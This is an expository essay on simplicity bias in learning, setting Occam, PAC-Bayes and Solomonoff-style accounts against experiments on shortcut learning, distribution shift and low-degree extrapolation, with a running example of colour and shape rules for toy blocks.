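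This may be the best answer to the gardener's question, because it doesn't depend on the universe having a short program. Even if each of the six probabilities had a million random digits, the observer could still describe the spreading with two numbers, given to whatever precision the observer can measure. The argument applies wherever a large-scale quantity is the sum of many small contributions that are nearly independent and follow much the same rule. It does not apply to ciphers, which people design so that simple operations produce output that looks random.

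A large-scale rule with few parameters can still be hard to work out from the details. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025) gives the example of a block made of alternating layers of a heat conductor and an insulator. In any one direction, a single number describes how fast heat spreads through the block. If the layers are equally thick and the two materials have values of 10 and 0.1, that number is 5.05 along the layers (the ordinary average) but about 0.2 across them (the harmonic average). Working it out therefore requires knowing how the materials are arranged as well as how much of each the block contains.

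### Natural maps and human choices

Another explanation applies the simplicity-bias bound to nature. Dingle and colleagues found that RNA folding and other natural processes produce simple outputs much more often than complex ones. In 2022, Iain Johnston and colleagues extended the argument to evolution. Genes work somewhat like a program, and random mutations are more likely to produce a short set of instructions than a long one. Simple and symmetrical structures should therefore be common in living things, even where natural selection does not favour symmetry for its own sake.

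If similar processes produce the labels that learners have to predict, simple labellings should be common too. This would hold in any domain where the process is strongly biased and has a much shorter description than its outputs. But Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* that this makes simplicity a good bet only on average, and that a particular task may still need a complex function.

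Some of the simplicity may also come from people. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* considers the view that the patterns come partly from how people classify things, collect data and combine them into datasets. For example, an image classifier receives only pixel values, but the way people gathered and sorted the pictures may have left simple patterns for it to find, even if nobody put them there deliberately. How much this explains varies between domains, and it may explain less for internet text, because people do little more than collect it.

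People also choose what to predict, and they tend to choose things that look predictable. This can't be the whole explanation, because people couldn't pick out predictable tasks if there weren't many of them. Given the temperatures, the dusk rule describes the gardener's sixty frost records in about 30 bits. If frost and everything else followed no pattern, fewer than one in 500 million sets of sixty yes-or-no records would have such a short description. A gardener who tried a new subject every day for a lifetime would almost certainly never find one.

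### Shared structure across domains

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real datasets from very different fields have low Kolmogorov complexity and that neural networks have a matching preference. They first compressed raw data with a standard program, counting the size of the decompression program as well:

| Dataset | Original data | Shuffled data |
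|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (text) | 393 MB | 837 MB |
| LibriSpeech (recorded speech) | 8.4 GB | 9.7 GB |

When compressed, the text was 53 percent smaller in its original order than when shuffled, but the speech was only 14 percent smaller. Uniformly random data would have practically no chance of compressing as well as either one.

Compressible inputs do not imply predictable labels, so the researchers compressed the labels too. A network that gives probabilities to labels can serve as a code for them. If $K(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the $n$ labels when given the inputs, then

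$$\frac{K(Y \mid X)}{n} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{CE}}{\ln 2} + \frac{K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + c}{n}.$$

$\mathrm{CE}$ is the network's average log loss, measured with natural logarithms, $K(p)$ is the length of the network's own description, and $c$ is a small constant. As in Hutter's method for partial theories, the total includes the bits needed to describe both the rule and its errors. Writing out the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 directly takes about 166,000 bits. Compressed networks greatly reduced the total for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and for most of the tabular datasets that Goldblum and colleagues tried.

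They also trained convolutional networks on tables of data, such as advertising clicks and airline delays, instead of photographs. They turned each row into a small image with one pixel for each feature. Neighbouring pixels were not especially related, so the networks' built-in preference for local patterns did not help. The networks still generalized well, and compression bounds explained most of their performance. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to a general preference for simplicity. That is a reasonable explanation of why the networks worked at all, but it does not show that they were the best choice for tables.

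To test language models, the researchers used number sequences generated by short formulas, which combine the number 2 and the position $i$ by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, $(2+i) \times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that generates it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to more complex sequences. Its largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences higher probabilities than much smaller versions did.

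GPT-3 could have acquired this preference from its training text. To find out whether the architecture has it too, Goldblum and colleagues had trained and untrained versions of GPT-2 generate 100,000 sequences of 100 tokens each, using only two tokens. They measured complexity by the length of the shortest block that gives the sequence when repeated. Fair coin tosses average 98.36 on this measure:

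| Model | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

The untrained models' preference for repetition is statistically beyond doubt but tiny, and nearly all of the trained models' preference came from training on text. The measure detects only exact repetition, so it may miss other regularities, and the untrained models favoured the simplest patterns much more clearly in sequences of ten tokens. Still, the result suggests that a language model's simplicity bias comes largely from its data, so the learner and the world are less separate than the forum participants' two facts suggest.

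### The statistics of photographs

Batterman and Woodward doubt that any single preference suits every domain. They argue that networks do well on photographs because of the particular statistics that photographs have. In the 1990s, Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park and measured how much the brightness varied at each spatial frequency $k$, which is high for fine detail and low for large shapes. They found

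$$S(k) = \frac{A}{k^{2-\eta}}, \qquad \eta \approx 0.19,$$

where $A$ depends on the overall contrast. This is a power law, which has no preferred scale, so zooming in or out leaves the statistics the same. When Ruderman turned every pixel black or white, $\eta$ changed only to 0.20.

Ruderman explained the pattern with an imaginary pile of cardboard shapes, each painted a random shade of grey and dropped in a random place. Two points have the same shade if they are on the same shape, and unrelated shades otherwise. If the shapes' apparent sizes follow a power law, the correlations between pixels do too. Real photographs also consist mostly of smooth regions with sharp edges between them. Batterman and Woodward suggest that this suits networks, because training tends to find functions that are also mostly smooth. Learning is also easier because few photographs show something halfway between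 a cat and a dog.

The power law alone cannot explain how networks tell cats from dogs, because artificial noise with the right correlations between pairs of pixels also follows it. Batterman and Woodward therefore look at correlations among three or more pixels. In images of handwritten digits, three-pixel correlations distinguished fours from sevens much better than two-pixel correlations. They also cite work by Maria Refinetti and colleagues, who found signs that networks first learn the average of each class, then correlations between pairs of pixels, and then more complicated correlations. This is a kind of simplicity bias, but it concerns which statistics a network uses first, not how many bits it takes to describe the network's function.

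Batterman and Woodward are not satisfied with the argument from physics, because a function that detects correlations among many pixels may be complicated even if the laws that produced the scene are simple. They also point to tables of data, where a small change in one column can matter a lot and neighbouring columns may be unrelated. Neural networks usually do worse on tables than decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. They conclude that no ordering of hypotheses from simple to complex can be right for all data.

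### Tasks that need a different bias

Teney and colleagues tested whether the usual bias is best by letting each task determine its own. They replaced the network's ReLUs, which are responsible for much of its bias, with an activation function made of straight segments between about 50 adjustable points. They repeatedly trained a network from new random weights, then adjusted the points to reduce its error on held-out examples. The results depended on the task:

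| Task | Learned activation function compared with ReLUs |
|---|---|
| Classifying images | Almost no improvement; the best function found from a ReLU start was a smoothed ReLU |
| Predicting an image's class number as a quantity | Clearly better, with more complex functions |
| 16 tables of real-world data | Better, closing the gap with decision trees |
| 22 arithmetic and similar tasks | 61.5% average accuracy with one shared function, against 19.9% |

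The experiment with class numbers is rather artificial, because classes such as cats and trucks are numbered arbitrarily. The tables are better evidence. On some of them, simple functions did best and ReLUs were nearly good enough, while on others accuracy peaked at a much higher complexity. Teney and colleagues think ReLUs suit images so well because researchers chose network designs largely by their performance on image tasks.

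However, complexity in these experiments means total variation, which is how much a network's output goes up and down between one data point and another. A function can have high total variation and still have a short description. For example, a short program can add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 27, even though the remainder changes abruptly. On this task, networks with the learned activation function, which looked like a sine wave, reached high accuracy about ten times as fast as networks with ReLUs. A decision tree with a few questions also has a short description, though its answers change abruptly. So the results are evidence against always preferring smooth functions, but they don't show whether short descriptions in some suitable language are useful everywhere.

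*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* also treats simplicity as only one of many biases that networks probably have. It suggests that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases well beyond simplicity.

If different domains need different biases, a general learner can include several and use data to choose among them. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone picked the best of 100 million models using 20,000 held-out examples, then with 99 percent confidence, that model's true error rate would exceed its error rate on those examples by less than 3.4 percentage points. They also combined a small image network with a large one and penalized use of the large one. The combination matched the better of the two on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100 it got 72 percent right, compared with 75 percent for the small network alone. Choosing this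 way works only if one of the candidates suits the task and the held-out examples come from the same distribution as later cases.

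## What each account predicts under distribution shift

Suppose a learner has to sort pictures of toy blocks into two boxes. Its 1,000 labelled training pictures each show either a red square, which belongs in box A, or a blue circle, which belongs in box B. A 20-bit rule based only on colour fits all of them, and so does a 60-bit rule based only on shape. The shape rule is correct. Someone then repaints the blocks, choosing each one's colour by coin toss, so half of the test pictures are mismatched, showing a red circle or a blue square.

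| Rule | Length | Training error | Occam bound on the gap (95% confidence) | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 20 bits | 0% | 9 points | 50% |
| Shape | 60 bits | 0% | 15 points | 0% |

The rule with the better guarantee does much worse. This doesn't contradict the Occam bound, which covers only further pictures from the training distribution.

No analysis of the training pictures can reveal whether shape or colour determines the box. A second world in which colour determines the box could have exactly the same training pictures and labels. A learner would then make the same predictions in both worlds, and each answer to a mismatched picture would be right in one world and wrong in the other. Any learner would therefore get at least 25 percent of the test pictures wrong in at least one of the worlds. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution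 Shift* (2026) proves a lower bound on error with a similar construction, in which two worlds differ only in the label of an input that never occurs in training. To do better in the actual world, a learner needs a reason from outside these pictures to prefer shape.

### A prior over programs

On the whole-universe account, the colour rule starts with a weight of $2^{-20}$ and the shape rule with $2^{-60}$, so the colour rule is $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, times as likely. Both rules predict every training label, so training leaves this ratio unchanged. If these were the only two rules, the predictor would give the correct label of the first mismatched picture a probability of about one in a trillion, a loss of 40 bits. If it then learned the true label, it would drop the colour rule and make no more mistakes.

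Recovery takes a little longer when the predictor includes all programs, because some of them add exceptions to the colour rule, such as "colour, except in picture 1,004". Naming one picture out of the first thousand or so takes about 10 bits, so the colour rule with three exceptions is still shorter than the shape rule. The predictor may get four or five mismatched pictures wrong before it switches.

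The regret bound allows for this. It limits the total loss to 60 bits, and the predictor can have lost at most 20 during training, because the 20-bit colour rule got every picture right. That leaves at least 40 bits for the shift. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives a related limit on the expected sum, over all pictures, of the squared difference between the predictor's probability for a label and the true probability. For yes-or-no labels from a 60-bit source, the result implies a limit of $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 60 \ln 2 \approx 21$, even over an infinite future. But the paper points out that such a general predictor allows no useful claim about its accuracy at any particular time, so the errors may all come right after the shift.

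These limits also assume that the predictor learns the true label after each prediction. If it receives no more labels after training on the thousand pictures, it will get every mismatched picture wrong, however many there are.

So far, the learner has seen only blocks. The account is meant to cover everything a learner observes, and more data can change the prediction. Suppose the learner has already learned to predict jigsaw puzzles and road signs, which requires recognising shapes. If recognising shapes takes up 50 of the shape rule's 60 bits, the shape rule now needs only 10 more bits, while the colour rule still needs 20. The learner therefore favours shape by a factor of about 1,000 before it sees a mismatched picture.

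Chernov and his co-authors prove a general result of this kind. If $x$ is the data so far, $y$ is the data to come and $\mu$ is the true source, then

$$\log_2 \frac{\mu(y \mid x)}{M(y \mid x)} \;\le\; K(\mu \mid x) + K(\ell(x)) + c.$$

The left side is the predictor's extra loss on the future data, $K(\mu \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program for the source when $x$ is available as input, $\ell(x)$ is the length of $x$, and $c$ is a constant. In one of their examples, the data consist of one complicated photograph repeated many times. The photograph contains about 6.3 million bits, so the ordinary bound would allow millions of errors. Once the learner has seen the photograph, describing the source takes almost no further bits, so the new bound allows only a small number of errors.

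Ebtekar and colleagues base their version of Solomonoff's method on this. They replace simplicity with accessibility, which is how easily something can be specified from the information one already has. The words "Text of Hamlet" specify all of *Hamlet* for someone who knows where to find the play, while someone else would need the full text. On this view, a learner with a long history can reasonably prefer the shape rule even though the colour rule is shorter on its own.

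This is probably the best way for the account to handle distribution shift, and its wide scope helps here. But the outcome depends on the learner's history. If the learner has also had to recognise colours, and this already covers 15 of the colour rule's 20 bits, the colour rule needs only 5 more bits and is preferred again.

### Limits on how far the data can shift

The frequentist guarantee lapses after the shift unless one adds an assumption about how large the shift can be. The simplest such assumption concerns the density ratio, which is how many times as common an input is in the test distribution $T$ as in the training distribution $D$. Suppose this ratio is never more than $B$, and the correct labels have not changed. If $e_h(x)$ is the probability that rule $h$ gets input $x$ wrong, then

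$$L_T(h) = \sum_x T(x)\,e_h(x) = \sum_x \frac{T(x)}{D(x)}\,D(x)\,e_h(x) \;\le\; B\,L_D(h).$$

If the shift makes no case more than 10 times as likely as it was before, a rule with a true error of 2 percent before the shift has an error of at most 20 percent after it.

In the example, mismatched pictures never occur in the training distribution, so no finite $B$ exists. Half of the test pictures are mismatched, so for the ratio to be at most 10, at least 5 percent of the training distribution would have to be mismatched too. About 50 of the 1,000 training pictures would then show a red circle or a blue square, and the colour rule would fail on all of them. The chance of seeing no mismatched pictures would be less than one in $10^{22}$. A limit on the density ratio thus protects the learner by making the training data likely to contain the cases that matter.

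The density ratio can also help in choosing between rules. Importance weighting, which Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed in 2000, weights each training example by its density ratio. If 50 of the 1,000 pictures were mismatched, each of those would get a weight of ten and each of the others a weight of about a half, so the colour rule's weighted training error would be 50 percent, the same as its error after the shift. But people usually have to estimate the ratio. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing work assumes either that the ratio has an upper limit or that the learner knows it exactly. Errors in the estimate carry over to the weighted training error, and more training pictures don't necessarily remove them.

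Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, avoid density ratios. They look at how often two rules in the learner's class disagree, and at how much this changes between the two distributions:

$$L_T(h) \;\le\; L_D(h) + \Delta + \lambda, \qquad \Delta = \max_{h',h''} \Big|\Pr_T[h' \ne h''] - \Pr_D[h' \ne h'']\Big|.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of training-distribution error and test-distribution error that any single rule in the class achieves, and $h^*$ is the rule that achieves it. The bound holds because whenever $h$ gets a test picture wrong, either $h^*$ also gets it wrong or the two rules disagree. They disagree on test pictures at most $\Delta$ more often than on training pictures, and on a training picture they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these probabilities gives the bound.

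If the class contains only the colour rule and the shape rule, they agree on every training picture but disagree on half of the test pictures, so $\Delta$ is 50 percent. The shape rule is always right, so $\lambda$ is zero. This makes the bound on the colour rule's error 50 percent, which is exactly its error. The bound on the shape rule's error is also 50 percent, although that rule makes no mistakes, so the bound gives no reason to choose shape over colour.

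The learner can estimate $\Delta$ without test labels by training a classifier to tell training pictures from test pictures. In the example, the best classifier answers "test" whenever colour and shape don't match, so the learner can tell that something has changed. But the estimate needs many pictures. Even for this class of two rules, the theorem adds 55 percentage points for sampling error with 1,000 unlabelled pictures from each distribution, and still adds 7 points with 100,000.

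Making the class simpler does not solve the problem. Suppose it contains only the colour rule. Then no two rules can disagree, so $\Delta$ is zero even though the colour rule fails on half of the test pictures. That 50 percent error is now in $\lambda$, which a learner can't estimate without labels from the test distribution. The learner therefore has to assume that some rule in its class works on both the training and test distributions. Bounds with these three terms are still a standard starting point, for example in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026).

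Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, address test inputs that never occur in training. Some bounds compare the correct label of each input before and after the shift, but the training distribution doesn't determine an "old" label for a red circle. Chen and Xia instead pair test inputs with training inputs so that the overall distance between them is as small as possible, then compare the labels within each pair. If repainting a block counts as a smaller change than reshaping it, a red circle is paired with a blue circle and their labels agree. If reshaping is the smaller change, it is paired with a red square and their labels conflict. The choice of distance therefore contains the preference for shape or colour. The method also requires labels from the test distribution, so it can measure the damage from a shift but can't predict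 it from the training pictures alone.

### Beliefs spread over both rules

In the PAC-Bayes account, the learner can divide its belief between the two rules. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, use the fact that if two rules drawn from the belief $Q$ disagree on a yes-or-no label, exactly one of them is wrong. The error is therefore half the probability that they disagree plus the probability that both are wrong. The first part needs no labels. One version of their bound is

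$$L_T(Q) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_T(Q) + \beta\,e_D(Q) + \eta.$$

Here $d_T(Q)$ is the probability that two rules drawn from $Q$ disagree on a test picture, and $e_D(Q)$ is the probability that both are wrong on a training picture. The factor $\beta$ is the largest density ratio among examples that can occur in training, and $\eta$ is the worst possible contribution from test examples that cannot. In the block example, $e_D(Q)$ is zero and $\eta$ is 50 percent, which leads to these figures if we ignore sampling error:

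| Belief in the colour rule | Half the disagreement on test pictures | Bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 62.5% | 25% |
| Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | 50% | 50% |

A learner with evenly divided beliefs can tell that the training data have not settled the question, because its rules disagree on unlabelled test pictures. The last row describes a learner that uses the prior $2^{-|h|}$ and updates it by Bayes' rule. This learner puts all but a trillionth of its belief on colour, so its rules hardly ever disagree and it gets no warning of the problem.

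Germain and colleagues also prove a bound that resembles the 2010 bound. Its last term is the difference between the two distributions in how often both rules are wrong. Neither they nor *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) identifies a way to estimate this term without test labels. In practice, Germain and colleagues assume it is small and leave it out. For the learner that relies on colour, the omitted term would be the whole 50 percent.

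Newer work combines PAC-Bayes with importance weighting. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) decomposes the difference between the test error and its weighted estimate into an ordinary generalization gap and a bias from errors in the estimated density ratio. This decomposition shows how much depends on the estimated ratio, but it doesn't provide a ratio for pictures that never occurred in training.

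### What a trained network would do

The empirical account makes no guarantee that distribution shift could invalidate. It predicts that a network will take the function that fits the training pictures and is simplest for that network, and apply it to the test pictures too. If the labels actually depended on colour, the same network would get every test picture right.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, make the argument in terms of the parameter-function map. Any parameter setting that computes either the colour rule or the shape rule fits the training pictures, but no setting computes both, because the rules give different answers to mismatched pictures. So if training behaves roughly like random sampling, the network will probably follow the rule with more settings. Scimeca and colleagues expected this to be colour, the simpler rule, and that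 is what they observed.

The 20 and 60 bits are lengths in a code that someone chose, and the network may rank the rules differently. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) suggests that a network relies on whichever cue it can learn in fewer passes through the data. The ranking also depends on the network's design. In an experiment on coloured digits, Teney and colleagues found that changing the scale of a network's internal values affected whether it learned the colour or the digit more easily. The account therefore gives a definite prediction only after someone has measured which rules are simpler for a particular network.

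In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) give conditions under which a preference for simplicity leads to the right answer. They assume that many functions fit the training distribution equally well and that the true one is the simplest of these by a measure chosen in advance. A learner that minimizes training loss plus a complexity penalty then finds the true function, even for inputs that never occur in training. If the true function is simpler than the others by a fixed margin, the extra loss on the test distribution falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples.

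The theorem is useful because it states exactly what one has to assume. In the block example, that assumption is false if simplicity is measured by length in bits, because the true rule is 40 bits longer than its rival. More pictures of red squares and blue circles would only make the learner settle more firmly on colour. With a measure that ranks shape as simpler, the same learner would be right about every mismatched picture. Nothing in the training pictures indicates which measure to use.

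### How counterexamples change the choice

A few mismatched pictures in the training data can overcome the preference for colour. Suppose that 1 percent of all labels are wrong at random, and both rules allow for this. When the correct box for a mismatched picture comes in, the shape rule gave it a probability of 99 percent and the colour rule gave it 1 percent. The picture therefore favours shape by a factor of 99, or $\log_2 99 \approx 6.6$ bits. Six such pictures almost cancel the 40-bit difference in length, and the seventh puts shape ahead. The number depends on how reliable the labels are:

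| Wrong labels | Evidence from one counterexample | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 bits | 5 |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 7 |
| 10% | 3.2 bits | 13 |
| 25% | 1.6 bits | 26 |

After the repainting, half of the pictures are mismatched, so someone who labels about 14 test pictures will usually have enough.

A learner that minimizes the sum of training error and the Occam bound needs more evidence before it chooses shape over colour. The bound on the gap between training error and true error is about 5.7 percentage points larger for the shape rule, so, without label noise, colour has to fail on 57 of the 1,000 training pictures before shape has the lower total. Most of those 57 failures are required only because the bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rules with few errors. A sharper inequality lowers the number to 12.

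Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, apply the same kind of calculation to neural networks. As in Hutter's method for partial theories, the learner minimizes the length of the rule plus the bits needed to encode the labels with its help. Only the second part grows with the number of examples $N$. The learner should switch from colour to shape when

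$$N \;>\; \frac{\text{extra length of the shape rule}}{\text{bits that it saves per example}}.$$

With 1 percent of labels wrong and 1 percent of training pictures mismatched, the shape rule saves about 0.065 bits per picture, and the switch to it happens at about 600 pictures. If 0.1 percent of pictures are mismatched, the switch happens at about 6,000. If no pictures are mismatched, the shape rule saves nothing and the switch never happens.

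More data can also do harm. Suppose that each training picture has a small mark in the corner that always matches the label, even when the label is wrong, and that a rule for reading these marks takes 200 bits. The rule is useless for pictures from anywhere else. It is 140 bits longer than the shape rule, but it avoids the 0.081 bits per picture that the shape rule needs to account for wrong labels, so it gives the shorter total after about 1,700 pictures. The learner would then rely on colour with fewer than about 600 training pictures, on the correct shape rule with between about 600 and 1,700, and on the marks with more. In the middle range, which Marty and colleagues call a robustness window, the preference for short rules protects the learner from a misleading rule that fits the training data better than the true one.

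They also suggest that training on varied data beforehand makes complex but correct rules easier to learn, because the network has already learned parts of them. This is the same effect as in the jigsaw puzzle and road sign examples, but it requires no assumption about the universe.

### What can replace the i.i.d. assumption

The commenter on Ruthenis's post wanted an assumption weaker than i.i.d. that would still justify trusting a rule that has predicted well so far. There are several candidates, and each involves a tradeoff.

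One assumption is exchangeability, which means the order of the examples doesn't affect their probability. The examples need not be independent. For instance, someone might pick one of several block factories at random and then draw every picture from that factory. If 1,001 pictures are exchangeable and exactly one is mismatched, it is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance that it comes last is at most 1 in 1,001. Versions of the Occam bound also hold under this assumption, because the training pictures are then like a random sample from a larger batch.

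People who trust a rule of thumb in effect treat the next case as exchangeable with the earlier ones. This judgement can be wrong even though the training data may contain no sign of the error. For example, nobody who saw only the first 1,000 pictures could tell that someone was about to repaint the blocks.

Mixing conditions suit data that arrive in order, such as observations from consecutive evenings in a garden. They require the dependence between two examples to fade as the time between them grows. Suppose the dusk rule's errors on successive evenings have a correlation of 0.5, and this halves with each further evening. Sixty consecutive evenings then give about as much information about the rule's error rate as 20 independent ones, so the learner still gets a guarantee, but a weaker one. The learner has to know how fast the dependence fades, or at least a limit on that rate. The usual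 results also assume that the process itself stays the same, so they cover a run of cold evenings but not a move from the valley to the hilltop.

The regret bound that Sterkenburg presents holds on every sequence, so it needs no assumption in place of i.i.d. It covers changes in the correct rule, although each change makes the description longer. Suppose the correct rule changes about every 100 pictures, and each change takes 60 bits to describe the new rule and 7 bits to specify when it starts. The bound then allows a loss of about 67 bits per 100 pictures, which is not much better than the 100 bits lost by always answering "50 percent".

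Even when the rule never changes, the bound barely limits the loss on the next picture. Someone who chose the shape rule from the start would do about 40 bits better at the shift than the predictor that begins with colour. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a rival can outperform their version of Solomonoff's predictor only to the extent that the rival already contains information about the data. By this standard, someone who chose shape already knew something about blocks that the thousand training pictures did not show.

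## Experiments on simplicity bias under distribution shift

Researchers have built many training sets like the one with the coloured blocks, in which several rules fit the data, and tested which rule a trained network follows. These tests can distinguish the empirical account, which predicts that a network follows the rule that is simplest for that network, from the whole-universe account, which favours the rule with the shortest program.

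### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shortcut learning is reliance on a feature that correlates with the correct label in the training data but not elsewhere. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using a definition of simplicity they fixed in advance. They counted a feature as simpler if a boundary with fewer straight pieces could separate the two classes using that feature alone.

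In one dataset, each example consists of 50 numbers. The first number is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one threshold separates the classes. For each of the other 49 numbers, the classes alternate across five bands of values, so separating them takes four thresholds. Any one of the 50 numbers is enough to predict the label perfectly.

To find out which numbers a network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, so that it no longer carried information about the label. Shuffling the first number lowered the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the others had no effect, even on the networks' confidence. The result was the same with 249 banded features and one simple one. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks reached 100 percent accuracy from the same number of examples, which shows that they were able to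 learn the banded features.

The researchers then joined pairs of images, with a handwritten 0 above a car for one class and a handwritten 1 above a truck for the other. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, even though one of them got 95.4 percent right when trained on the photographs alone.

These results agree with the empirical account, but the bias was stronger than one might expect. A large network could have combined many features, which would have made it less sensitive to a small change in any one of them. Averaging several independently trained networks did not help, because they all used the same feature.

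The networks still preferred the simple feature when it was the worse predictor. In another dataset, the first number was uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so a rule based on it alone could be right at most 95 percent of the time. The other numbers, now with seven bands each, still predicted the label perfectly. The networks got about 95 percent of new examples right, and about 50 percent after the researchers shuffled the first number. The preference for simplicity therefore reduced accuracy even without distribution shift.

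A learner that minimized total description length would eventually switch to a banded feature. Switching saves one bit on each uninformative example, or 0.1 bits per example on average, so the learner should switch once it has ten examples for every extra bit in the banded rule. Either the sample was too small to cause the switch, or training does not minimize description length in such cases.

All of this evidence comes from artificial data. Shah and colleagues conjecture that misleading features in real data, such as the background of a photograph, also tend to be simple. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain that earlier researchers used partly synthetic images because they had no general definition of a feature. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) proved that,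 for one kind of dataset, the bias grows stronger in the later stages of training. They suggest that what a network has learned midway may therefore transfer better to new distributions, and their experiments on images support this.

### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty and colleagues tested their compression theory on networks that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. Each picture could contain two cues besides the digit's shape. The digit could be coloured red or green, and there could be a watermark at the edge, made of a column of 32 black or white pixels.

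The pictures came from two groups, and the meaning of the colours was reversed between them. Each group had its own list of random watermark patterns. A network that had memorized the patterns could identify the group and then read the label from the colour, even when the label was wrong. The researchers used two main set-ups:

| Set-up | Simpler cue | Best accuracy | More complex cue | Best accuracy | Bits saved per label by the complex cue |
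|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of the pictures from one group, no watermarks | Colour | 75% | Shape | 100% | 0.81 |
| Equal groups, 15% of labels wrong, 50 patterns per group | Shape | 85% | Watermark and colour | 100% | 0.61 |

To predict when a network would switch, the researchers needed a description length for each rule. They trained a network on a few examples in which only one cue was informative, recorded its log loss on the next block of examples, added that block to the training data, and repeated this. They took the rule's length to be the total loss minus the loss the fully trained network would have had on the same examples. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples.

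In the first set-up, networks with little data relied on colour, and more data moved them from this shortcut to shape. In the second, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data, and networks with more data used the watermarks, so limiting the data protected against that shortcut. When the researchers varied the reliability of the cues and the number of watermark patterns, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the networks changed over gradually, while the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

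This strongly supports the empirical account, because it predicts when the choice will change as well as which rule comes first. But the researchers measured description length with the same kind of network whose choice they wanted to predict. Their result shows that how quickly a network learns each cue separately indicates which cue it will use when several are present, but not that the network prefers short programs in general. The networks were also small, and the cues were easier to separate than those in most real data.

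### Low-degree functions outside the training data

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied networks trained without some combinations of inputs. Each input is 1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of inputs, and the degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. They hypothesized that among the functions that fit the training data, a network learns the one with the least weight on high-degree products.

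Suppose the correct output is $x_1x_2$ and the training data never contain an example in which both inputs are −1. The function $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ then fits all the training data and has a lower degree:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Correct output $x_1x_2$ | Low-degree function $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 (never in training) | 1 | −3 |

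Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on this task, with 13 irrelevant inputs added. It learned a function very close to $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, so its answer for the missing combination was badly wrong but predictable. They also proved that certain simpler models behave this way.

Another of their tasks is evidence against program length as the measure of simplicity. They arranged 15 inputs in a circle, and the correct output was the sum of the products of all triples of neighbouring inputs. A short program can compute this by treating every triple alike. The training data left out every case where the first three inputs were all −1. The transformer replaced the product of those three inputs with a lower-degree expression and kept the other products. A program for the function it learned has to treat one triple as an exception, so it is probably longer than the program for the correct function.

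The preference for low degree has exceptions. Some other networks learned a mixture of the low-degree and the correct function, and high learning rates could shift the mixture away from low degree. The preference could also weaken or disappear when there were few irrelevant inputs. In transformers where each position can use only earlier positions, it disappeared for two of eight placements of the relevant inputs, but only when the researchers also removed positional information.

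The researchers also used this preference by training a network first on inputs with very few −1s and then gradually allowing more, so that it could build up from low-degree products. The network learned the product of 30 inputs, which the same network could not learn from 100,000 examples in the usual order.

### Longer inputs

Length generalization means doing well on inputs longer than any in the training data. It involves an extreme distribution shift, because the longer inputs have probability zero in training. A standard example of failure is parity, which is the product of all the inputs when each is 1 or −1.

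Abbe and colleagues treat the number of −1s in an input as its length. If each training example contains at most $r$ of them, some function of degree $r$ or less fits every example. They proved that for the parity of $k$ inputs, the average squared error of the lowest-degree function is greater than $\binom{k-1}{r}^2$. With 15 inputs and at most six −1s in training, the error is more than nine million, whereas always answering 0 gives an error of 1. An ordinary multilayer network only partly followed this pattern. As the researchers allowed fewer −1s in training, the function it learned contained less of the full product and more low-degree terms.

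*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves a related result for data in which the later inputs stay fixed during training. The lowest-degree function that fits such data ignores the later inputs, so it fails whenever the correct function depends on them.

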